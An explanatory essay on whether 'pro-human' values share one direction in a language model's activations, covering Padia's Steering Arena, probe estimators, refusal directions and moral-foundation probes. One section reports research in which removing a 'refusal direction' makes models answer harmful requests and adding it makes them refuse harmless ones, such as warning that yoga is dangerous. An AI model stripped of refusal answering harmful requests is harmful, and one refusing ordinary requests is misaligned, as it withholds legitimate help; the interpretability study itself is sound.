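# Whether "pro-human" values form a single direction in a language model's residual stream

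## What it means for values to be one direction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of those numbers, including whether a text is in French or English, whether a review is favourable, and whether a request is harmful. They can use such a direction to measure how much of the concept a text contains, and sometimes to change what the model writes. In 2026 Soham Padia, a machine-learning engineer and researcher, extracted a direction for "pro-human values" from an open model, using examples of fifteen values, including empathy, fairness and accountability. If one direction covered all fifteen, a developer could monitor or adjust a model's values with a single number. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "one direction" means.

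### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. A step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then works on each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector and leave the old contents in place:

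new vector = old vector + attention output + network output

Every token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference. The vector's value at a particular layer and token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

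Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher takes the vector d = (0.6, 0.8) to stand for kindness. It is a direction, which here means a vector of length one, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of an activation onto d is their dot product, found by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results. For the activation (2, 1), that gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. For (4, −3), it gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so by this measure the text that produced the second activation contains no kindness, even though that activation is longer.

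Projection depends on the activation's length. The activation (6, 3) points the same way as (2, 1) but projects to 6 instead of 2 because it is three times as long. Cosine similarity divides the length out, so both vectors have a cosine of 0.89 with d, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Steering means adding a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model writes. Adding 2d, which is (1.2, 1.6), to the kindness-free activation (4, −3) gives (5.2, −1.4) and raises the projection from 0 to 2.

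The cosine also compares two directions with each other. If empathy were (1, 0) and fairness (0.6, 0.8), their cosine would be 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. That would be unremarkable in two dimensions but a very large overlap in the 5,120 dimensions of the model Padia used, where two random directions have a cosine of around 0.014 (one divided by the square root of 5,120). Even so, each direction would account for only 36 percent of the other's squared length, which is the square of the cosine.

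*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that one layer can hold exponentially more features than it has neurons, provided that few are active at once and their directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A model therefore has room to represent fifteen values separately, so lack of space would not explain why they shared one direction, if they did.

### The linear representation hypothesis

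The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's models. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The term "linear representation hypothesis" became common after 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

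Much of that growth followed from demonstrations that directions can be used to change a model's output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the single words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed this approach into a research programme. They distinguished reading a concept from controlling it, and they studied broader concepts than sentiment, such as honesty, morality, power-seeking and fairness. Padia's project belongs to this line of work.

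In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three senses of "linear", a term that had been used loosely until then. In the subspace sense, the differences between all pairs that illustrate a concept point in the same direction, so the difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman". In the measurement sense, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers) can tell which value the concept has. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues proved that a suitable inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles, unifies the three senses.

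That last condition poses a problem for comparing values by cosine, because training a model determines only its output probabilities. Stretching the space of its internal vectors and compensating in the vectors that stand for output words changes the angles but leaves the probabilities exactly the same. For example, stretching the second coordinate of the empathy and fairness directions above by a factor of three lowers their cosine from 0.6 to 0.24. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory of Park and colleagues covers only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model, roughly where Padia looked. A cosine between two values is safest as a comparison with other cosines from the same layer of the same model, and is unreliable as an absolute measure of how much the values have in common.

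The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a model uses is a direction, has not held up. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for current types of model, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses. The weak form, that some features are directions, is safe but nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can count as one of the features that are not directions.

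Lee and colleagues' solution is to specify the model, layer, feature and set of texts, and then test that specific claim. They describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which the choice of feature made a large difference. The model had learned the board game Othello from records of games. Linear probes for black and white pieces in its activations were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99 percent. The activations contained the information, but researchers had first looked for it under a different description. "Pro-human" is also a description that somebody chose, so the result of a test may depend on that choice.

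### Refusal, the best-known single direction

Researchers studied refusal as a single direction before they studied values that way. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other. When they removed the resulting direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model, asked for the benefits of yoga, warned that yoga could be dangerous.

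This is good evidence that one direction is enough to switch refusal on and off, but weaker evidence that the models have only one such direction. Arditi and colleagues put all kinds of harmful requests into the same average and then selected the single most effective vector, so their procedure could not have found a second.

Later work found more than one direction for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusal into 11 categories. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concern questions too incomplete to answer, or requests that treat the model as a person with a body. They computed a direction for each category from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones. On Gemma-2-9B, a chat model from Google, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with several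 pairs close to a right angle. The safety refusals clustered apart from refusals over missing abilities or information.

Yet steering along the different directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together, and at the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, most directions pushed both above 90 percent. When nearly everything is refused, refusal rates can't be used to distinguish the directions. The wording did vary, however. One direction produced moral judgments, another terse confusion, and another reminders that the speaker is not human. Among the exceptions was the direction for incomplete requests on Qwen-7B-Chat, which left the refusal rate at about 50 percent, the same as without steering.

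Removing directions was more informative. When Joad and colleagues removed any single category's direction from Gemma, they undid no more than about 14 percent of its refusals to harmful prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 81 percent. They infer that the kinds of refusal share a common core but also have parts of their own. Results from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few components from a large learned set, also suggested this. A small number of components recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few.

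The case for a shared core rests on the removal experiment and the autoencoder, because the cosines alone would not establish it. Ten of the 11 directions take their benign prompts from one pool, so those ten start from roughly the same point. Suppose the averages for hate speech, incomplete questions and benign prompts were all equally far from each other. They would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions leaving the benign corner would have a cosine of 0.5, which is the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues observed. This would be true even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common except that neither resembles the benign pool.

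Joad and colleagues cite two revisions that go further. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that each mediate refusal, and Zhang and Sun (2026) split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal. So the position at the end of 2026 is that a single direction can control refusal in many chat models but poorly describes how those models represent it. These findings don't establish whether the same holds for values. Joad and colleagues studied three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and make no claim about base models like Padia's, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

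### Padia's fifteen values

Steering Arena is Padia's public, non-commercial research project. Visitors submit short pieces of text, and a server scores how far each one moves a model's activations along a fixed direction, d. The model is OLMo-3-32B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI with 64 layers. Padia used 135 contrastive pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers of nearly equal length, one more pro-human than the other, and derived d by fitting a linear probe to the differences between the answers' activations. The pairs illustrate 15 value axes: empathy, respect, trust, fairness, inclusion, integrity, accountability, privacy, safety, boundaries, conflict resolution, feedback, learning, ownership and leadership. Padia fitted one direction to all the pairs together, an average of nine per value, so d is a pooled direction.

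Here "pro-human" means whatever the better answers in 135 pairs have that the worse ones lack, as far as this model represents the difference. The list of values is not based on an ethical theory, such as a utilitarian or Kantian one, which would explain why these values belong together and give some guidance when privacy and safety conflict. Padia acknowledges on the project's limitations page that d is "not a ground-truth morality axis" and that the examples lean towards the workplace. The lean is visible in the list, which includes feedback, leadership and ownership alongside empathy and fairness.

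### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that these fifteen values are one direction may mean, first, that projections onto d separate better answers from worse ones. Held-out separation measures how often the better answer has the higher projection in pairs that were not used for fitting. On Steering Arena, d scores 1.00, the maximum.

A stronger claim is that the values share a representation. If so, a direction fitted only to the empathy pairs should resemble one fitted only to the fairness pairs, and should also distinguish the two members of each fairness pair. The strongest claim is that adding a multiple of d to the residual stream while the model writes should change its behaviour on all fifteen values at once.

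It is tempting to let success on the first of these stand in for the rest, so it helps to see how a pooled direction can pass while the values share nothing. Imagine that each value has its own direction, v₁ to v₁₅, and that all fifteen stand at right angles to each other. Form the pooled direction by adding them up and scaling the sum to length one:

d = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₅) / √15

Suppose the better answer in a new pair about empathy differs from the worse one by exactly one step along the empathy direction. The projection of that difference onto d is 1/√15, or about 0.26. Because it is positive, d ranks the pair correctly, and the same holds for privacy, trust and the other twelve values. d therefore separates held-out pairs perfectly, even though the cosine between any two values is zero. With real, noisy activations, 0.26 might be too small a margin, but in thousands of dimensions it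 need not be. A held-out test would reveal that the values are separate directions only if it left a whole value out of the fitting. In this imaginary model, a direction built from the other fourteen has a projection of exactly zero onto the missing one, so it ranks that value's pairs no better than chance.

A shared representation does not necessarily affect behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but showing that later layers use this information to produce the next word requires intervening on the activation.

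A successful intervention is weak evidence that the values share a direction. Adding d in the imaginary model would shift all fifteen values by the same small amount even though they are unrelated, and in the refusal experiments quite different directions increased refusals by nearly the same amount. The choice of what to measure afterwards also matters. In the steering check on Steering Arena, adding d made the model's writing kinder, but kindness is not one of the fifteen values, and a model may well write more kindly without being any more careful with somebody's private data.

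## Extracting one direction from pairs of answers

Padia computes d in six steps: write pairs of answers, record the model's activations, take their differences, fit a direction, remove unwanted components and rescale. Most steps involve a choice, and several of those choices limit what d can be evidence for.

### From two answers to one difference

In one of the nine empathy pairs that Steering Arena publishes, the prompt is "My friend is grieving their pet. How do I help?" The more pro-human answer, labelled "chosen", is "Sit with them and say the loss is real." The other, labelled "rejected", is "Remind them it was only an animal."

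Padia kept the two answers in each pair within about one word of each other in length, on average, so that d could not simply represent length. Padia also kept the rejected answers plausible. The pairs don't reward plain agreement either, since the eleven chosen answers that open with yes or no are split six to five.

To process the pair about the pet, Padia runs OLMo-3-32B twice, once on the prompt followed by the chosen answer and once on the prompt followed by the rejected one. Each run yields an activation of 5,120 numbers at the last token. The pair's contribution is the difference between them:

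δ = R(chosen) − R(rejected)

If each activation had two numbers instead of 5,120, R(chosen) might be (5, 3) and R(rejected) might be (4, 1), so δ would be (1, 2). The subtraction removes whatever the prompt adds equally to both activations. Some of the prompt's influence remains because the model processes the prompt and answer together. This is useful because whether an answer is callous can depend on the prompt. Calling a pet "only an animal" is callous when a friend is grieving, but would be harmless in a biology lesson.

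Subtraction also removes any absolute level, so the differences can show which of two answers is more pro-human but give no zero point for judging whether a single text is pro-human.

All the answers end in a full stop. The activation there can reflect empathy in the answer because attention has brought in information from the earlier words. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations over the last word and the full stop moved the model's verdict towards "true". When they plotted activations from the last word instead of the punctuation, the clusters sometimes reflected the word itself, such as "China", whether or not the statement was true.

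The main alternative to reading only the answer's last token is averaging over all its tokens. Padia rejected averaging because it would reintroduce length as a signal, but reading only the last token has a drawback too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter chat model using AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Last-token probes did best on new material for sycophancy, where the replies differed mainly in the final word. They did worst at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread through the text, scoring 0.69 against 0.77 for the best probe. Padia's answers differ from beginning to end, so they resemble the high-stakes conversations more than the sycophancy replies.

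### Three estimators

Once there are n differences, a researcher needs a rule for turning them into one vector w. The simplest is the difference of means, which averages them:

w = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

This equals the average chosen activation, μ₊, minus the average rejected one, μ₋.

A logistic probe, which Padia used for d, treats the problem as prediction. It assigns pair i a probability σ(w·δᵢ) of being in the right order, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In its standard form, fitting means finding the w that minimises

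−Σ log σ(w·δᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe assigns a low probability to correct orderings. The second term penalizes very long vectors, and the researcher sets its strength, λ.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference of means and corrects for how much activations vary within each class:

w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction around their class average. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes the difference of means as the special case of LDA in which that spread is the same in every direction. When the spread is uneven, the two methods give different directions. Suppose the class averages differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The difference of means is (1, 1), while LDA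 divides each coordinate by its variance and gives (0.25, 1). The angle between them is 31 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.86.

The logistic probe diverges for another reason. At the minimum of the formula above,

λw = Σ (1 − σ(w·δᵢ)) δᵢ

so w is a weighted sum of the differences, in which each weight is the probability that the probe still gives to the wrong order. Pairs that are hard to separate count for more. If λ is very large, all the weights approach one half and the result points the same way as the difference of means. If λ is tiny, only the hardest pairs matter, and the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap for them.

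Marks and Tegmark describe how logistic regression can give a misleading direction. Suppose the data also vary in a second feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature, while the difference of means still points along it. The tilt helps classify similar data, but it makes the vector a worse guide to how the model represents truth.

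LDA requires inverting the covariance matrix. Padia's pairs supply only 270 activations, which span at most 268 of the 5,120 dimensions after the two class averages are subtracted, so the matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adds a small constant to its diagonal. A larger constant brings LDA closer to the difference of means. The agreement between any two of the three estimators therefore depends on their settings as well as on the model.

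### Removing unwanted directions

Because the fit picks up whatever sets the chosen answers apart, Padia estimated separate directions for length, sentiment and action as opposed to inaction, and removed them from d by the Gram–Schmidt procedure. For an unwanted direction c of length one, the step is

d′ = d − (d·c)c

If d is (0.6, 0.8) and c is (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to c. The final normalisation step divides this by its length to give (0, 1). When there are several unwanted directions, the procedure first makes them perpendicular to one another, so that removing one does not bring back part of another.

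Padia releases d in "seasons", each with a fixed model and direction. Season 1 used Llama-3.1-8B, and Seasons 2 and 3 used OLMo-3-32B. In Season 2 Padia removed only length and sentiment, which left d with a cosine of 0.150 to the action direction. In Season 3 Padia also removed the action direction, and according to Steering Arena the cosine fell to 0.004, below the 0.014 expected by chance. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.150 is a small correction that turns d by less than nine degrees.

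Action may still affect projections onto d even if d is perpendicular to an estimate of "action". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the direction in which a model stores a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost perpendicular. Gram–Schmidt removes the component of d along one estimated vector, and only tests on new text can show whether action still affects the projections.

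### Why separating the pairs proves so little

Before any removal, a direction that ranks all 135 pairs correctly is certain to exist, provided the 135 differences are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. In 5,120 dimensions that is the normal case. Write the differences as the rows of a matrix D, and let y be a list of 135 ones. Then

w = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y

satisfies w·δᵢ = 1 for every pair, so the chosen answer always projects higher.

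This argument holds whatever the answers say. If y is any sequence of +1 and −1, such as the results of 135 coin tosses, the formula gives a direction that matches it perfectly. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a positive projection onto both of the differences (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its difference to (−1, −1), and the vector (1, −2) then has a positive projection onto both differences. Padia would need more than 5,120 pairs before some labellings became impossible to fit.

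Held-out pairs are a real test because a direction fitted to random labels should rank about half of them correctly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran this control on probes that predict whether a model will follow the developer's or the user's instruction when the two conflict. Their best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 with the true labels. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498. Padia's held-out separation of 1.00 is therefore good evidence that the chosen answers share something that the rejected ones lack.

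This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the pairs are near-copies. In one pair, "a cashier accidentally gave me far too much change", and in another, "a cashier hands me way too much change". 42 scenarios occur twice in different words, so the 135 pairs cover only 93 situations. If a researcher held out a random fifth of the pairs, about half of the held-out ones would have a near-copy among the pairs used for fitting. Keeping both versions of a scenario on the same side of the split would avoid this.

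Even a clean split would test d only on more text of the same kind, and a perfect score there is compatible with good or poor performance on other kinds. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. On role-play dialogues, which expressed deception in a different way, the best of the five scored 0.706. The top score was 0.992 on another outside test that kept the format of the training data.

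### Choosing the layers

Each layer has its own activations, so Padia also had to choose which layer to use. For Season 2, Padia compared layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 and chose layer 24, which Steering Arena reports had the best held-out separation. A later sweep of all 64 layers found a separation of 1.00 at every layer, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. The better argument for layer 24 is that adding d there changed the model's writing.

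If the pairs separate perfectly even after the first layer, vocabulary alone may be enough to tell most of them apart. At that point, the activation at the full stop has had only one round of attention, so it contains a blend of information about the preceding words but has had little chance to represent what they mean together. That would not be unusual. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests methods for detecting 500 concepts in text. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* for it, a classifier that only counts words averages 0.914, against 0.942 for the best method.

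Padia replaces held-out separation with the margin over shuffled labels. The margin measures how far apart the projections of chosen and rejected answers are, so it can keep growing after accuracy reaches its maximum. In thousands of dimensions, even random labels produce some margin on the pairs used for fitting, so a layer's margin is meaningful only relative to that baseline.

Suppose that every difference has length one and any two have a cosine of 0.1. The best direction for 135 such differences gives each the same projection, a margin of √(0.1 + 0.9/135), or 0.33. If coin tosses decide which answer in each pair counts as better, the part the differences share roughly cancels, and the best possible margin is about √(0.9/135), or 0.08. Both directions rank every pair as labelled, but the first margin is four times the second.

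In Padia's sweep this measure peaked at layer 25, 39 percent of the way through the model, and declined smoothly in later layers. OLMo-3 has two kinds of layer, one that attends to all earlier text and one limited to a recent window, but the two performed alike at similar depths. In Bajwa and Poesio's 32-layer model, deception was easiest to read at a similar depth, layer 12, while sycophancy and high stakes were easiest to read at layers 19 and 20. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to form. By that standard, whatever separates Padia's pairs is fairly simple, although depths in different models are only roughly comparable.

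For Season 3, Padia replaced layer 24 with four layers, 19, 23, 27 and 31, and used one direction for all of them. Padia wanted to make the score harder to exploit, since the winning text on the public leaderboard had been optimised against layer 24 alone. Sharing a direction is reasonable because neighbouring layers have similar contents. The change lost some sharpness, as the margin on the pairs fell by 13 percent, from 0.2719 to 0.2365. The new direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the old one.

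### How far the estimators agree

Steering Arena now reports that the logistic direction has a cosine of 0.738 with the difference of means direction and 0.783 with the LDA direction from the same pairs. Padia at first reported much lower cosines, of only 0.40 to 0.44. These seemed a serious caveat, because such disagreement between three standard methods would mean that the data do not pick out one pro-human direction and that d is partly a product of the method.

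Between these figures, Padia moved from layer 24 to the band and removed the action direction. Removing that direction turned d by less than nine degrees, which can't by itself explain the rise from 0.44 to 0.738, because the angle shrank from 64 degrees to 42. Moving to the band may have contributed if part of the earlier disagreement was noise specific to one layer. The settings of the other two estimators could also matter, for the reasons given above, so the increase should not be read as a discovery about the model.

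Padia has also withdrawn the claim that the choice of estimator mattered. Steering Arena reports on its limitations page that the difference of means direction behaved the same as the logistic one in a pre-registered test, one whose plan is recorded before the results come in. This removes the practical worry that d's results depend on using a logistic probe. The two directions still differ, though. Their cosine is 0.738, so about 46 percent of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other.

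Directions that perform the same classification can have little in common. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted all three estimators to one dataset and obtained balanced accuracies of 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA. The average cosines between the directions were only 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296, and the lowest is hardly more than would be expected from two random directions. In *AxBench*, which uses 144 training examples per concept, the difference of means averages 0.942 at detection and the linear probe 0.940.

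Two vectors can therefore separate the classes equally well but point in different directions, and one may steer the model better than the other. In the experiments of Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the direction that separated the classes best worked poorly for steering. Comparisons between values should therefore use the same estimation method for each value. If an empathy direction and a fairness direction came from different estimators, a cosine of 0.7 between them would be hard to interpret, because different estimators may agree no better than that even when applied to the same pairs.

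### What 135 pairs can support

A language model drafted the pairs, which gives them a uniform style. Every pair answers a request for advice, mostly with short instructions, and about half of the situations arise at work. Even the empathy and privacy pairs therefore illustrate those values within a narrow kind of text, so a direction common to all fifteen may partly reflect the format.

The drafting also affected word choice. The word "just" appears in 18 rejected answers and two chosen ones, and "quietly" appears in ten rejected answers and no chosen ones. Matching the lengths of the answers does not remove these cues, which are common even in carefully made paired datasets. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a list of releases by Foad Namjoo and colleagues, includes a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Their audit removed pairs in which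 surface features revealed the right answer, leaving 476 of the 790 pairs.

The small number of pairs affects the directions estimated for individual values more than the pooled direction. If any two differences again have a cosine of 0.1, and all fifteen values share exactly one true direction, the average of all 135 differences would have a cosine of 0.97 with that direction. The average of one value's nine differences would have a cosine of only 0.71 with it, and the estimates for two values would have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other, even though their true directions are identical. Because of the near-copies, thirteen of the fifteen values have only six distinct scenarios among their nine pairs. If the near-copies add no information, the cosine between the estimates for two of these values drops to 0.4.

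## How much separate values have in common

A pooled direction can rank every pair correctly even if the values have nothing in common, as in the imaginary model with fifteen perpendicular directions. The values in a real model might instead overlap partly or almost entirely, and a pooled direction would pass the same test in either case.

### How pooling hides the differences

Let v₁ to vₖ be the directions of k values, each of length one, and suppose that any two of them have the same cosine, c. Call their sum s. Its squared length is

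‖s‖² = k + k(k − 1)c

because each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and of c with each of the k − 1 others. For the same reason, the dot product of one value with the sum is 1 + (k − 1)c. Dividing this by the length of s gives the cosine between any one value and the pooled direction:

cos(vᵢ, s) = √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

The mean of the directions points the same way as their sum, so the formula holds for the mean too. With fifteen values, the result is 0.26 if the values are unrelated (c = 0), 0.56 if c is 0.26, and 0.90 if they are nearly interchangeable (c = 0.8). All three results are positive, so the better answer scores higher on the pooled direction in every case, provided the activations are not too noisy. We can therefore infer almost nothing about c from Padia's held-out separation of 1.00.

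The pooled direction resembles unrelated values only because each of them went into the sum. If a researcher fits the direction to the other fourteen values instead, its cosine with the missing value is

c√((k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2)c))

which is zero when c is zero.

| Cosine between any two values | Cosine of a value with the direction pooled from all 15 | Cosine of a value with the direction pooled from the other 14 |
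|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Leaving a value out thus shows whether it shares anything with the others, but is less good at showing how much, because even a cosine of 0.15 may be enough to rank pairs correctly in 5,120 dimensions. A useful version of the test would also report how far apart the answers are along the direction built from the other values, compared with their distance along the left-out value's own direction.

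### Two tests of sharing

Besides leaving a value out, a researcher can fit one direction to each value's own pairs and compare the directions by cosine.

Both methods are already in use elsewhere. *BACH-V* (2026) trains a separate linear probe for each of several human values, using 720 sentences per value, and tests every probe on every value's texts. High scores on a probe's own value and low scores on the others indicate that the probe is specific to that value. The same design applied to Padia's pairs would give a 15-by-15 table, where good separation off the diagonal would indicate that the values have something in common.

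*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's yes-or-no answers affect its later ones. For each question, it takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No". It averages these differences over three domains other than the one under study to get a shared direction, then splits each question's difference into its projection onto that direction and a remainder. Applying this method to values would show how much of the empathy direction the other fourteen values can account for.

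Steering Arena reports neither test. Its published checks of held-out separation, unwanted directions, a set of control pairs and steering all concern the pooled direction. The project's description of its public repository lists the directions from different layers and their audits, but no direction for a single value. Every published pair is labeled with its value, so anyone able to run OLMo-3-32B could do both tests without writing new examples.

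The cosines would be the harder result to interpret with only nine pairs per value. Noise that lowers the cosine between identical directions from 1 to about 0.5 would lower a true cosine of 0.26 to about 0.13. A researcher could correct for this by splitting each value's pairs in half, fitting a direction to each half, and using the agreement between halves as the ceiling for cosines between values, but each half would contain only four or five pairs.

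Leaving out a value works better with so little data, since 126 pairs remain for fitting. It also keeps most near-copies of the test pairs out of the fit, because both versions of a scenario nearly always illustrate the same value. Nine correct rankings out of nine would happen by chance once in 512 tries, or once in 64 if the pairs cover only six distinct scenarios. But some of Padia's values overlap in meaning. Leaving out accountability would still leave ownership in the fit, and leaving out privacy would still leave boundaries. Removing overlapping values together would be a stricter test.

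Similar accuracy on different values would not show that the values share a direction. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi divided harmfulness into subcategories and measured how well a model's activations separated each one over the course of training. All the subcategories had nearly the same AUROC curve. But early in training, the scores fell sharply when they removed overlapping vocabulary or tested on other kinds of text. They concluded that a high AUROC on familiar material is not a reliable sign that a direction represents the concept.

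### Six moral foundations in OLMo-2

The closest available measurements are of moral foundations rather than Padia's values. According to Moral Foundations Theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, human moral judgment draws on at least five or six innate concerns: care versus harm, fairness versus cheating, loyalty versus betrayal, authority versus subversion, sanctity versus degradation and, in a later addition, liberty versus oppression. Care, fairness and liberty are the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

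Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted a separate probe to each foundation in OLMo-2 1B, a small base model with 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions from the same institute as Padia's model. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and eight for testing. In each pair, one sentence invoked the foundation and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence, trained the probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, and scaled its weights to length one to get a direction.

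All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy at some layer, and most were near it from the first layer on. Accuracy therefore could not show how the foundations relate to one another. For that, Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions and distinguished three possible outcomes:

- **Collapse:** the directions converge on a single one that marks moral content in general, and their mean cosine approaches 1.
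- **Isolation:** the directions are perpendicular, and their mean cosine approaches 0.
- **Integration:** the directions are distinct but overlap, and the pattern of overlap reflects known relationships between the foundations.

Over layers 6 to 15, where the directions were most stable, the mean cosine between pairs of directions was between 0.23 and 0.27. At layer 7 it was 0.26, and the individual cosines ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. By the formula above, each of the six directions has a cosine of about 0.62 with the mean direction, so the mean direction accounts for 38 percent of each direction's squared length.

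Reblitz-Richardson calls this integration. The directions are distinct and overlap, which fits the first half of the definition, but evidence for the second half is missing. The individualizing foundations were no closer to one another than to the binding ones. The test was weak, because six foundations divide into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. The lowest observed was 0.40.

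The paper also gives two other statistics, but neither adds much. One is the share of the six directions' variation that lies along their first principal component, the axis that captures more of it than any other. This share was 0.38, compared with 0.18 for random directions. Reblitz-Richardson points out that for directions with roughly equal cosines, the share is (1 + (k − 1)c)/k, where k is the number of directions and c is their mean cosine, so it is the mean cosine in another form.

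The low cosines rule out collapse into a single direction. The other statistic is the number of components needed to cover 90 percent of the variation after subtracting the average direction. It was five at every layer, which Reblitz-Richardson also takes to rule out collapse. But the subtraction removes what the directions share, so six directions with a cosine of 0.95 between every pair would also leave five equal components.

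The mean cosine was similar in two related models, at 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The common part seems to form early in training. Across 37 saved versions of the 1B model, the mean cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. Probe accuracy had levelled off by then, so the foundations' directions kept moving apart after the probes could already detect every foundation.

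Such figures are sensitive to details of fitting. In an earlier run without a fixed random seed, the figure jumped between 0.38 and 0.28 from one saved version to the next. The samples are also small, with 32 training pairs per foundation for 2,048 dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson refitted each probe 200 times, each time on pairs redrawn at random with repeats. In the stable layers, the new directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. Directions from entirely new pairs would agree less, because each redrawn sample contains, on average, about 63 percent of the original pairs. Independent noise pulls cosines between foundations towards zero, so the foundations may well have more in common than the measured cosine of 0.26 indicates.

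### What the comparison texts contribute

For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built the same kind of probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013, about a twentieth of the 0.26 for moral concepts, even though each probe reached perfect accuracy.

The comparison with tense and sentiment is good evidence that the method does not create overlap by itself. It is weaker evidence that the overlap among the six moral foundations is unusual, because the foundations all belong to one subject, while tense and sentiment have no particular reason to be related. Six kinds of sport, each contrasted with matched sentences about something else, might also share a direction simply because they are all sports. A group of related non-moral concepts would be a fairer comparison. It is also unclear whether what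 the foundations share is moral or merely evaluative.

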